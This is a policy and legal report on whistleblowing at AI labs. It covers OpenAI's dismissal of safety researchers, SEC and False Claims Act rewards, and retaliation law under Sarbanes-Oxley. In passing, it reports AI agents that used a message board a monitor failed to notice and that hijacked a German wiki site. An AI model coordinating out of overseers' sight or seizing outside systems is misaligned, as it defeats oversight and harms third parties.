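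More details emerged later in October. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert through the messaging app Signal. OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

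A researcher who uses disappearing messages can't later show that a conversation was harmless, though the messages don't prove a leak, since many people use them routinely. American brokerages have to keep their employees' business messages, and in December 2021 the SEC fined J.P. Morgan Securities $125 million for failing to keep those that staff had sent on personal phones and WhatsApp. AI labs have no such duty, but employees who talk to outsiders for work can protect themselves by using a company-approved channel that keeps a record.

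Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted all the answers by 13 November. According to Constantin, they also wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

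OpenAI may have good evidence but be unable to publish it without revealing secrets or private messages. It could still give each researcher a written list of the policies they broke and the dates. Without such a list, other employees cannot tell which conduct to avoid, and a court would later have to work out whether the stated reason was the real one.

### When talking to outsiders is part of the job

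The three researchers have a weak legal position if OpenAI fired them only for what they told outsiders. Charlie Bullock, whose comments appear in Nolan (2026), *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, explains that California's whistleblower protections don't cover people who give information to private organisations or the press. He thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups, but adds that the dismissals could be wrong even if they were legal.

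The case is unusual because OpenAI had invited some of these outsiders in. It let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records for six days after the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Someone in that job has to disclose confidential information. For example, if an evaluator asks why a monitor failed to notice the agents' message board, a useful answer may require explaining how the monitor works, which is secret. Giving that explanation in a scheduled meeting is part of the job, but the company may call it a leak if the employee continues the conversation that evening in a private chat or mentions a newer model that the investigation doesn't cover.

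OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He says the company objected to a document about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He thought he had removed everything sensitive, and says such sharing was normal at the time. OpenAI said it did not fire him for raising security concerns internally.

Finance has clearer rules for outside auditors. Sarbanes-Oxley forbids a public company's officers, and anyone acting under their direction, from misleading or pressuring the auditor. An accountant who answers an auditor's questions honestly is helping the company obey the law, whereas an AI researcher needs the company's permission to answer METR's questions.

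This problem will affect more employees as labs admit more evaluators. By mid-November OpenAI had what Mowshowitz calls "somewhat embedded evaluators". Each arrangement with evaluators should state in writing which employees may speak to them, about which models and systems, and through which channels. It should also promise that no one will be fired for an honest answer within those limits, and name someone who can quickly decide doubtful cases.

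### The case for secrecy

AI labs have better reasons for secrecy than many companies do. A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the lab's safeguards, and the lab cannot get the weights back. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. He had uploaded files to a personal cloud account while building ties to Chinese technology companies. At first, a security team might struggle to tell uploads like his from those of a whistleblower saving evidence. The Free Press Journal notes that OpenAI's dismissals followed the arrest of one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a room where executives met.

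Warnings can also spread dangerous knowledge. A complete report on a model's ability to help make a pathogen could include the questions that got past its safeguards and the answers it gave. Competition is another reason for confidentiality. A rival that learns an expensive training method for free can catch up faster, which costs the first company money and may pressure it to shorten its safety tests.

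These arguments support keeping information from the public and competitors, but they are much weaker reasons to keep it from an official who is bound to secrecy. A company can also use secrecy to hide its own failures. According to Nolan, OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but did not disclose it until independent researchers found out.

### How drug and finance law name safe recipients

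Drug companies give the FDA trade secrets, including the full recipe for a medicine and how they make it, and federal law makes it a crime for officials to reveal them. A factory employee who tells an FDA inspector about a hidden change to the process is therefore talking to someone who is allowed to see the secret and must protect it.

Bank examiners can likewise read confidential files, and a bank can give them privileged legal documents without losing the privilege against others. Someone who brings a qui tam suit files it under seal, so that the government can investigate for at least 60 days before the defendant or the public sees the complaint. In each case, the law specifies who receives the information and restricts what they may do with it.

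SB 53 partly follows this model. It names the attorney general and federal authorities as recipients and exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. But it does not protect disclosures to the outside evaluators who could best understand the technical evidence.

Medical privacy law offers a possible solution. A hospital employee who believes in good faith that the hospital is endangering patients may show patient records to a health regulator or to the employee's own lawyer. The employee may also take them to an appropriate accreditation organisation, which can be private, to report misconduct or a failure to meet professional standards. An AI law could similarly approve a few evaluation organisations to receive reports if they keep the information confidential, meet security standards and have no financial ties to the lab or its competitors. This would address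 much of the concern about leaks without giving employees a right to send documents to any researcher they trust.

### What to settle before sharing anything

An employee should work through these questions in order, and send nothing outside the company until they have dealt with the last one.

1. Who will receive it? A regulator with authority over the problem is usually safer than an outside evaluator, and an evaluator is safe only within the limits the company has set. For work with evaluators, get those limits in writing. Classified information has its own authorised recipients, and an ordinary regulator or private lawyer may not be one of them.
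2. What does it contain? Separate the facts that show the problem from model weights, code, customers' data, privileged legal advice and instructions that could help someone cause harm. If a description is enough, don't send the document. Note whether the facts suggest a violation of law or only a danger, because the trade-secret immunity depends on this.
3. How did the employee get it? A report that arrived in the normal course of work is much easier to defend than one found by searching a colleague's files or using access that should have ended. Anyone who opens something by mistake should report it in writing and keep a note of when they did so. They should not delete records or forward files to a personal account.
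4. What does an independent lawyer advise? An employee's own lawyer can check the contract, the equity plan and the relevant whistleblower law, and can receive trade secrets in confidence about a suspected violation. At the first meeting, describe the documents and ask whether to bring them.

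## Reporting to a regulator, and rewards for doing so

An employee who has evidence and a lawyer can take a concern to a government agency. Most agencies accept such reports but pay nothing for them. Two American routes do pay: the SEC's award programme for tips about securities violations, and qui tam suits under the False Claims Act. Both usually take years, and neither pays unless the accused party ends up paying a large sum.

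### From a tip to an SEC award

Anyone can send the SEC a tip through its website, including people who don't work for the company or live in the United States. A person who wants to stay anonymous and still qualify for an award must go through a lawyer. The process then has five steps:

1. SEC staff read the tip and decide whether to send it to investigators, pass it to another agency or take no action.
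2. Investigators interview witnesses and can get authority to demand documents. They may ask the whistleblower to explain what the documents mean. This stage often lasts two years or more.
3. The SEC settles with the company or takes it to court. The case qualifies for an award only if the financial sanctions exceed $1 million.
4. The SEC posts a notice of the case online, and the whistleblower has 90 days to apply. Someone who misses the notice can lose the award.
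5. Staff recommend an award or a denial, the whistleblower can object, and the SEC decides. An award is 10% to 30% of the money actually collected.

According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a whistleblower normally receives the full 30% if that is no more than $5 million and nothing counts against them. Otherwise the percentage depends mainly on how important the information was and how much the person helped investigators. Using the company's internal channel can raise it, while taking part in the wrongdoing or waiting too long to report can lower it. In fiscal 2025 the SEC reduced eight awards for delay.

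If an employee reports internally first and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the tip as if it had arrived on the date of the internal report. Compliance staff and internal auditors usually can't receive an award for reporting what they learn in those jobs, unless they have waited 120 days after reporting it internally or another exception applies. This restriction probably doesn't cover a safety evaluator at an AI lab, but it might cover one who works in the compliance team.

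An employee who goes to the press first can also lose the award. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* describes a man who told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme. He gave the SEC the same information only when its investigation was well under way, and a federal appeals court agreed that the SEC owed him nothing.

### What the SEC has paid

In fiscal 2025, which ended that September, the SEC received about 27,000 tips, about 12,000 of them from two people. It granted awards to 48 people and denied them to 275, so about one in seven of those who got a final decision succeeded. One of the successful whistleblowers had identified key witnesses and saved investigators a lot of time, but received no money because the SEC had not collected any.

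The latest figures are better. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports 65 awards worth more than $158 million in fiscal 2026, even though the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter (*SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, Whistleblower Network News). The table combines Smoak's figures with earlier years' figures from *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026).

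| Fiscal year | Total awarded | Awards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.25 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

The averages are a poor guide to what a typical whistleblower receives. One person received $279 million in 2023, nearly half of that year's total. Wang found that by early August 2026, three people had received almost 90% of that year's award money, while 14 had received less than $500,000 each.

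Future awards may be smaller because they depend on how much the SEC collects. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, down from $8.2 billion two years earlier, although a single cryptocurrency case accounted for more than half of the earlier figure.

Even if an AI lab has broken securities law, the penalty may be too small for a whistleblower to qualify for an award. In March 2024 the SEC brought its first cases against investment advisers that had exaggerated their use of AI. The two firms paid $225,000 and $175,000, far below the threshold.

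### How a qui tam suit works

To start a qui tam suit, the employee's lawyer files a complaint under seal in federal court. The lawyer also gives the Justice Department a written account of essentially all the evidence. The employee may not discuss the suit publicly while the seal lasts. The seal initially lasts 60 days, but the government usually asks the judge for more time to investigate, so it often lasts for years.

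The government then decides whether to join. If it does, it takes over the case and the whistleblower receives 15% to 25% of the recovery. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone and receives 25% to 30% of anything they win. This share is larger because the whistleblower's lawyers have to do the work and may spend years on a case that brings in nothing.

Only the first person to sue over a fraud can claim a share. Courts usually dismiss a suit based on facts already public, unless the person suing was an original source of them. An AI researcher who publishes the evidence online before suing may therefore have no case.

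The amount recovered through qui tam suits depends heavily on whether the government decides to pursue them. According to the Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics*, whistleblowers have filed 18,253 of these suits since Congress overhauled the law in 1986. The suits have produced about $61 billion in settlements and judgments, 87% of it from cases that the government pursued. The whistleblowers received just under $10 billion, or 16% of the total.

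In fiscal 2025 whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits under the False Claims Act, and new and older whistleblower (qui tam) suits together produced $5.34 billion. Total recoveries under the act, including cases the government started itself, were also the highest ever, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. But whistleblowers received only $330 million that year, about 6% of the qui tam total. The government counts a judgment when a court enters it but pays the whistleblower only after collecting the money. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *False Claims Act Insights* (2026) notes that about $1.8 billion of the total came from two cases then on appeal. The larger was a $1.6 billion judgment against Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, none of which the government had yet collected, according to The Anti-Fraud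 Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*.

Health programmes account for about 77% of the money from qui tam suits since 1986, and defence contracts for 8%. An AI lab that sells models to the Pentagon is more like a defence contractor than a drug company. Only 41 of the new qui tam suits in 2025 mainly concerned the Defense Department.

The most useful precedents for AI may be the cybersecurity cases. Ropes & Gray counts nine settlements in fiscal 2025, worth over $52 million in total. In one, the biotechnology company Illumina paid $9.8 million over claims that it had sold federal agencies gene-sequencing machines with insecure software. The government argued that the bills were false whether or not anyone had hacked the machines. A former Illumina director received $1.9 million. An employee whose lab had misled a federal customer about a model's security could bring a similar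 claim without waiting for an attack.

### The constitutional challenge to qui tam suits

Some companies argue that qui tam suits are unconstitutional. The US Constitution gives executive power to the president, requires the president to see that the laws are carried out, and sets out how the government must appoint its officers. The companies say that a private person who sues on the government's behalf exercises executive power without an appointment and without enough control by the president.

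In September 2024 a federal judge in Florida accepted part of this argument and dismissed a case brought by Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor who had accused her employer and others of overcharging Medicare. The judge ruled that Zafirov was acting as an officer without having been properly appointed. A federal appeals court reversed that decision on 1 September 2026. According to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*, the court held that a whistleblower's role is not an office because it is temporary and limited to a single case.

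The appeals court sent the two arguments about presidential power back to the Florida judge, so the dispute isn't over. Companies have raised the same objections in two other appeals courts, including in the Janssen case. The Supreme Court declined to take up the issue in May 2026, but three justices have said the objections are substantial.

Employees can still file these suits everywhere in the country. If the Supreme Court struck them down, the government could still sue companies itself under the False Claims Act, but employees would lose the right to start a case and claim a share of the money recovered.

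### Ranbaxy, from the first check to the payment

Dinesh Thakur's case shows how long a successful report can take. In August 2004 Rajinder Kumar, Ranbaxy's head of research and Thakur's superior, asked him to check the company's data. World Health Organization inspectors had found signs of faked results at a laboratory that tested Ranbaxy's HIV drugs, and Kumar wanted to know how widespread the problem was. Thakur's team compared the data Ranbaxy had given regulators with the company's own records and found problems with more than 200 products in over 40 countries.

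Kumar presented the findings to a committee of directors and resigned when the company did not act on them. Thakur left in April 2005 and wrote to the FDA under a false name that August. Inspectors visited one of the factories in February 2006, and federal agents searched Ranbaxy's New Jersey offices a year later. Thakur filed his qui tam suit in April 2007. In September 2008 the FDA blocked imports of more than 30 drugs from two Indian factories.

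Ranbaxy settled for $500 million in May 2013, nearly eight years after Thakur's first letter. Of this, $150 million was for the criminal case, and Thakur received no share of it. The other $350 million settled the civil claims, and about $232 million of that went to the federal government. Thakur received $48.6 million, about 21% of the federal part, which is within the range for a case that the government joins. Prosecutors charged no individual executive.

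The FDA acted much sooner than the court, but it took three years to block the drugs. Its inspectors had to visit the factories and compare records before they could prove what Thakur had told them. An AI lab may release several new models in three years, so an agency would need to be able to act within weeks on a report about one of them.

### Harry Markopolos and the SEC

In 1999 Harry Markopolos worked for an investment firm in Boston that wanted to match the steady returns of Bernard Madoff's fund. He soon concluded that those returns were impossible. Madoff claimed to buy shares in large companies and protect them with options, contracts that limit losses when prices fall. Markopolos calculated that there were not enough of these options on the market to protect a fund of that size.

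Markopolos wrote to the SEC's Boston office about Madoff in May 2000 and sent further warnings over the next eight years. The best known, from November 2005, was titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud" and listed about 30 warning signs. SEC staff in New York opened an investigation but gave little weight to Markopolos because he neither worked for Madoff nor invested with him. In May 2006 Madoff gave them his account number at the depository that holds most American shares. Madoff later said he had expected them to catch him within days, but nobody used the number to check his trades.

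Madoff confessed in December 2008, by which time his clients had lost close to $20 billion of their own money. In 2009 the SEC's inspector general found that the agency's investigators were inexperienced and had never taken the basic step of checking the trades with an outsider. The SEC has since set up a central office to log and sort tips.

Markopolos had a good argument, but the officials reading it did not know enough about options to follow it. An AI researcher could have the same problem with a lawyer in a state attorney general's office. Starting the report with facts an official can check without understanding machine learning would help, such as the date of a test, the file where the company keeps the result, and the public statement that contradicts it.

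### Brook Jackson's suit over a vaccine trial

In September 2020 Brook Jackson spent 18 days as a regional director at Ventavia, a company running trial sites in Texas for Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine. She accused Ventavia of falsifying data, following up slowly on side effects and letting staff see which patients had received the vaccine. She reported this to the FDA on 25 September, and Ventavia fired her the same day.

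Jackson filed a qui tam suit against Ventavia, Pfizer and another contractor in January 2021. The government declined to join. In 2023 a judge dismissed the suit, partly because the government had known about her allegations and continued to pay for the vaccine, so the alleged faults could not have mattered to its decision. Jackson filed a revised complaint. In March 2024 the government asked to join the case and have it dismissed. It said that the FDA had the trial data and stood by the vaccine, and that the suit would waste public resources. The judge granted the request that August.

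Ventavia had enrolled about 1,000 of the trial's roughly 44,000 participants, so even serious faults at its sites were unlikely to change the overall result. But according to the *BMJ*, a medical journal, the FDA did not inspect the sites after Jackson's complaint, and no court tested her evidence at trial. The government had good reason to defend the vaccine, but it had also approved and bought it.

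The same could happen to an AI employee who sued over a model that the Pentagon uses. If the Pentagon learned of the problem and kept buying the model, the company could argue that the problem did not matter to its customer. The government could also ask the court to end the suit.

### Evidence that rewards bring out more wrongdoing

In 2010 the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales published a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Among the cases exposed by someone outside top management, employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In health care, where employees can often bring qui tam suits, they exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

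This doesn't prove that the money was the reason. Health companies also employ many doctors and nurses with professional duties to patients, and employees can compare the companies' detailed bills with the treatment given. The study includes only frauds that became public.

Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos tested the effect of money more directly in 2021, using rulings by some federal appeals courts that increased what whistleblowers could expect to earn from qui tam suits. Where expected payments rose, people filed more suits, and the government investigated for longer, joined a larger share of the cases and settled more of them. If the money had mainly attracted weak claims, the government would probably have joined a smaller share.

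Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied past whistleblowers to work out how a government office for AI whistleblowers should operate. They chose 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and spent 1.5 to 3 hours researching each. At least 26 of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and eight had a financial one. The only one who might have acted purely for money was Markopolos, who correctly accused Madoff of fraud.

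These figures understate the possible effect of rewards, because only four of the 30 had used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker found that at least 17 of the 30 faced retaliation and at least 13 suffered damage to their careers. A reward can therefore matter even to someone with a moral motive, because it can replace some of the income they expect to lose.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample has serious limits. It is small, consists of famous cases and leaves out people who stayed silent or whose reports achieved nothing. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, for example, but anonymous whistleblowers are much less likely to become famous and so to be included. The cases can suggest what whistleblowers go through, but they can't show how often reports succeed or how many more people would come forward for a reward.

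### Objections to rewards

Britain's two main financial regulators considered paying for information in 2014 and decided against it. They found no evidence that American rewards had increased the number or quality of reports, and pointed out that rewards benefit only a few people and are expensive to run. The 2021 study weakens their first objection. In 2025, Britain's tax authority began paying informants 15% to 30% of the tax it recovers in some large cases.

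Rewards can also attract false or useless reports, which can create a lot of work. Two people sent the SEC 12,000 tips in one year. The agency can ban people who repeatedly make frivolous award claims, and it banned five in fiscal 2025. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm as long as the agency rarely acts on them. That is reasonable for an agency that can recognise false tips, but a small AI office might need weeks to find out that a technical claim is wrong.

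Employees might also let wrongdoing continue so that the penalty, and their share of it, grows. The SEC can cut awards for delay, which reduces this temptation. In AI, delay could be dangerous, so a reward scheme should penalise it heavily.

Financial rewards could also crowd out moral motives, if people who would have reported out of duty come to see reporting as a transaction, or if colleagues come to see whistleblowers as bounty hunters. Beri and Baker report that experiments on this have produced conflicting results. This crowding out may matter more in AI than in banking, because many researchers at the leading labs know one another.

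Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, argued in 2023 that the SEC has too few staff to examine every tip properly and relies in practice on private lawyers to pick out the good ones. A small group of specialist lawyers, some of them former SEC officials, represents many award winners. These lawyers work largely in secret and prefer cases that are likely to pay well. A tip about a serious danger that carries only a small penalty may therefore never get the agency's attention.

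This is a strong argument against copying the SEC's programme without giving it enough staff, but a weaker one against rewards themselves, since the government could pay for more people to read the tips, or for independent lawyers to advise whistleblowers whose cases would earn little. Beri and Baker suggest that an AI whistleblower office include an advice service to help employees judge whether they have reasonable cause to report.

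### Who could receive a report about an AI lab

Several authorities could act on a report about an AI lab, but none was set up mainly to investigate warnings from AI employees.

| Authority | What it can act on | What it can do | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Violations of SB 53 and other state law | Demand documents and sue | None |
| EU AI Office | Breaches of the AI Act by developers of general-purpose models | Demand documents, test models and propose fines | None |
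| SEC | Misleading investors | Demand documents, sue and impose penalties | 10% to 30%, if sanctions exceed $1 million |
| US Justice Department | Fraud on the federal government | Investigate and take over a qui tam suit | 15% to 30% |
| Federal Trade Commission | Deceiving consumers | Demand documents and order changes | None |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | No rules of its own to enforce | Test models when companies agree | None |

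The state's attorney general is the obvious place for most California employees to report a violation of SB 53. The office can force a company to hand over records, and its suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in shows that it is willing to sue a large lab. But that suit came four months after an incident that was already public, and the office may be slower to act on a private warning that needs technical work to confirm. SB 53 doesn't require it to investigate a report or reply by any deadline. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary of the reports it has reviewed from covered employees, which will give outsiders a first idea of how many people report to it.

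California also has a separate mechanism for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services. That office specialises in disasters such as fires and earthquakes and does not enforce SB 53, so an employee who wants an investigation of the company should also tell the attorney general.

New York's RAISE Act puts a new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. This is the regulator that fined Barclays $15 million. Its staff know how to examine a company and handle confidential reports, but the department will have to train or hire people with the technical skills to judge a model.

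The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest powers. It opened an encrypted online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. It can also demand access to a model to test it. In 2025 the office had more than 125 staff, but they also work on research, industry policy and the rest of the AI Act. An American employee can report to the office but can't count on European law for protection from an American employer.

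CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, has some of the most relevant technical knowledge of any federal body. It tests models for dangerous abilities under voluntary agreements with the labs, so it may understand a warning about a failed evaluation better than the SEC would. But it can't demand a company's records or fine the company. The Federal Trade Commission can demand records, though it would usually have to show that the company misled its customers. An employee who needs both technical understanding and legal power may have to report to two agencies, after checking with a lawyer that each is authorised to receive the report.

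Demand for such expertise would grow if governments agreed on international limits for AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower programmes among six ways to check that countries are complying. These programmes could start sooner than monitoring devices on AI chips, some of which still need years of research. But Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how well the programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. For example, a secret project with twenty carefully chosen staff might never produce a whistleblower.

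### What a reward would be worth at an AI lab

SB 53 offers no reward, and neither would the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. If California copied the SEC's percentages, a report that led to one maximum fine of $1 million would earn the whistleblower $100,000 to $300,000. If the state also copied the SEC's requirement that penalties exceed $1 million, that whistleblower would receive nothing, while a report that led to three maximum fines would earn $300,000 to $900,000.

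Kokotajlo expected to lose about $1.7 million of equity at OpenAI. To pay a whistleblower that much, the sanctions would have to total about $5.7 million at an award rate of 30%, which is at least six maximum fines, or $17 million at 10%, which is at least seventeen. Whistleblower lawyers often take up to 40% of an award. After a 40% fee, the client would keep $1.7 million before tax only if the award were about $2.8 million, which would require sanctions of about $9.4 million at the 30% rate or $28 million at 10%.

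Low penalties also make it harder to find a lawyer. A 40% share of a $100,000 award is $40,000, which would not cover a long investigation with technical experts. The specialist lawyers who prepare tips for the SEC would have little reason to take the case, which is an extreme form of Platt's problem.

Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a larger percentage of sanctions than the SEC does, unless the sanctions are high enough to make up for what the whistleblowers risk. A larger percentage would not help much under SB 53, because even a whistleblower who received the entire fine would get only $1 million. Paying the entire fine or more would also be unwise, because an employee and a company could then plan a violation together and recover the fine through the reward.

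Raising the penalties would do more. If California could fine a large developer 3% of its annual revenue, as the EU can, even a company just above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold could be fined $15 million. A whistleblower's share of that would be $1.5 million to $4.5 million. Companies would fight higher penalties, and Beri and Baker warn that suddenly introducing very generous rewards could also make companies resist audits. They suggest policymakers start with a narrow set of laws and extend the programme gradually.

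## Proving retaliation and what a win pays

A whistleblower who never qualifies for a reward can still claim compensation if the company fires them for reporting. The Sarbanes-Oxley procedure for these claims matters even at labs the Act doesn't yet cover, because the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would copy most of it and California's SB 53 uses nearly the same test of proof.

### From dismissal to a jury

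Suppose Google fires an engineer at DeepMind's California office on 1 March, five weeks after the engineer told a manager that the company had hidden a failed safety test from investors. The engineer has 180 days, until 28 August, to file a complaint with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the part of the Labor Department that investigates retaliation. The 180 days start when the company tells the engineer about the decision, even if the last day of pay comes weeks later, and negotiating over severance doesn't pause them.

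The case then goes through these steps:

1. OSHA interviews the engineer and checks whether the complaint describes something the law forbids.
2. It sends Google the allegations and a summary of the evidence. According to rules published by OSHA (2015), it must give the employer a chance to respond and present witnesses, and must investigate, within 60 days of receiving the complaint. In practice it often takes much longer.
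3. An investigator, who represents neither side, interviews witnesses and reads documents.
4. OSHA dismisses the complaint or orders a remedy. An order to give the engineer the job back takes effect immediately, even if Google objects.
5. Either side has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing before a Labor Department judge. An employee who misses this deadline usually loses the claim for good.

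If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, the employee can take the case to federal court and have a jury decide it from scratch (GovInfo). A decision is final only after appeals within the department have ended, which rarely happens that fast. So an employee whose complaint OSHA dismisses can usually still take the case to a jury, provided they object to the dismissal in time.

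Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections* reports that OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, while complaints rose slightly. That works out at about 29 new complaints per employee in 2025, up from 22 in 2023. The Labor Department has proposed moving 38 of the 114 to a new civil rights office, which would handle Sarbanes-Oxley cases among others.

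### What each side has to prove

The employee must show that each of four things is more likely than not: that they made a protected report, that the employer knew about it, that the employer punished them, and that the report was a "contributing factor" in the punishment. The employer can still win by proving with clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report. This is a higher standard, which requires the employer's account to be highly probable.

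Suppose Google answers that it fired the engineer for missing two deadlines. The engineer only has to prove that the report played a part in the firing, not that the deadlines were an excuse. Google must then show that it would have fired the engineer even without the report. It will struggle to show this if two colleagues missed more deadlines and kept their jobs. If it fired them too, the engineer will probably lose.

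This test is generous by American standards. An employee who sues over age discrimination, for example, must prove that they would have kept the job if not for their age.

### Contractors' staff and the need to tell the SEC

In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), two former employees of private companies that managed Fidelity's mutual funds said the companies had punished them for reporting problems. The funds were public but, like nearly all mutual funds, had no employees of their own. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the employees. According to Justia's *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Court reasoned that protecting only a public company's own staff would have excluded the whole mutual fund industry from the law.

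The *Lawson* ruling may be narrower than it sounds. Morgan Lewis' *SOX Protections for Employees of Public Companies' Contractors and Subcontractors* (2014) notes that the Court mentioned possible limits, such as requiring the contract to last a significant time. OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Protection Provision* (2018) adds that a contractor's employee is protected only for reporting conduct by or on behalf of the public company. Someone at a testing firm with a long contract to evaluate Google's models could therefore have a claim if they were punished for reporting that Google misled its shareholders about the results. But an employee of a privately held lab that does some work for a public company could not rely on *Lawson* for protection after reporting that the lab had deceived its own investors.

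Paul Somers, a vice president at the data-centre owner Digital Realty, said the company fired him in 2014 after he reported suspected securities violations to senior managers. He missed the Sarbanes-Oxley deadline and sued under Dodd-Frank, which normally gives employees six years and lets them go straight to court. In *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he could not use Dodd-Frank because he had not told the SEC before the company fired him.

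The Court also explained that once someone has reported to the SEC, Dodd-Frank can protect them even if the company punishes them for an internal report. An AI employee who believes their lab has misled investors may therefore be better protected if they send the SEC a written report before, or at the same time as, telling a manager. This won't help someone whose concern has nothing to do with securities law.

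### Trevor Murray's fourteen years against UBS

Trevor Murray joined the Swiss bank UBS in 2011 to write research for clients about bonds backed by commercial mortgages. SEC rules required him to certify that the research reflected his own views. In December he told his supervisor, Michael Schumacher, that two people on the trading desk were pressing him to slant it, and in January 2012 he said the pressure was getting worse. Schumacher told him to keep the desk happy.

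Two days before the second complaint, Schumacher had suggested that UBS dismiss Murray or move him to the trading desk, despite having given him a strong review. The desk didn't want him, and UBS fired him within four weeks. If Murray had made only the second complaint, in January, UBS could have argued that it planned to remove him before he complained. An employee who raises a concern aloud should confirm it in a dated email the same day.

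Murray first sued under Dodd-Frank, but in 2014 a judge sent that claim to private arbitration. He then brought a Sarbanes-Oxley suit, which employers cannot force into arbitration. UBS argued that it had cut his job in a round of layoffs. In 2017 a jury found for Murray and awarded him $903,300. The trial judge called it one of the closest cases she had seen.

An appeals court threw out the verdict in 2022 because the jury had not been asked whether UBS meant to retaliate. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed it in February 2024. According to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the Court held that an employee must prove that the report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer was hostile. A manager who likes a whistleblower but fires them to keep the peace with another department can still break the law.

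Murray then lost the verdict a second time. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), two of three Second Circuit judges held that this was too broad. Jurors might have found UBS liable because whistleblowing generally tends to get people fired, or because the report changed only how UBS dismissed him, for example by leading it to consult a lawyer first.

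The third judge, Myrna Pérez, replied that no reasonable juror would read the words that way. The jurors' questions during deliberations were good evidence for her view. They asked whose actions counted as UBS's and whether it mattered if someone had merely declined to fight for Murray, so they were clearly thinking about why UBS had fired him in particular.

The decision also cost Murray the $1.77 million that UBS would have had to pay towards his legal bills (Insurance Journal (2025)). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in November 2025. In February 2026 a judge ordered a complete retrial, and in March the two sides settled, according to Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al* (2026).

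The result may now depend on where an employee works. In a 2025 petition to the U.S. Supreme Court, Murray's lawyers counted eight federal appeals courts that define a contributing factor in the broader way. One of them covers California, though it used that definition in a railway case. An engineer in San Francisco can therefore probably rely on the broader definition, but a colleague in New York cannot.

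### How often employees win

In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly studied every Sarbanes-Oxley decision by the Labor Department in the Act's first three years, more than 700 of them. Employees won 3.6% of the cases that OSHA decided and 6.5% of those that went on to the department's judges. Many lost on legal grounds, such as filing late or working for an employer the Act didn't cover. Moberly concluded that officials had read the law too strictly and sometimes misapplied it.

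Congress later extended the filing deadline from 90 to 180 days and made clear that the Act covers subsidiaries. Employees still rarely win at this stage. The table totals the Sarbanes-Oxley results OSHA published for fiscal 2018 to 2023.

| Result at OSHA | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 466 | 58% |
| Settled | 156 | 19% |
| Employee moved the case to federal court | 89 | 11% |
| Employee withdrew the complaint | 83 | 10% |
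| OSHA found for the employee | 9 | 1% |
| Total | 803 | |

Moberly's figure for OSHA covered only cases that OSHA decided. By the same measure, employees won 9 of 475 cases in the later period, or 1.9%.

These figures understate an employee's odds of being paid, because far more employees are paid through settlements than through rulings. The table also leaves out the results of cases that moved to court, which may include some of the strongest. But it doesn't show how much the settlements were worth, and a company may pay a small sum just to end a weak claim.

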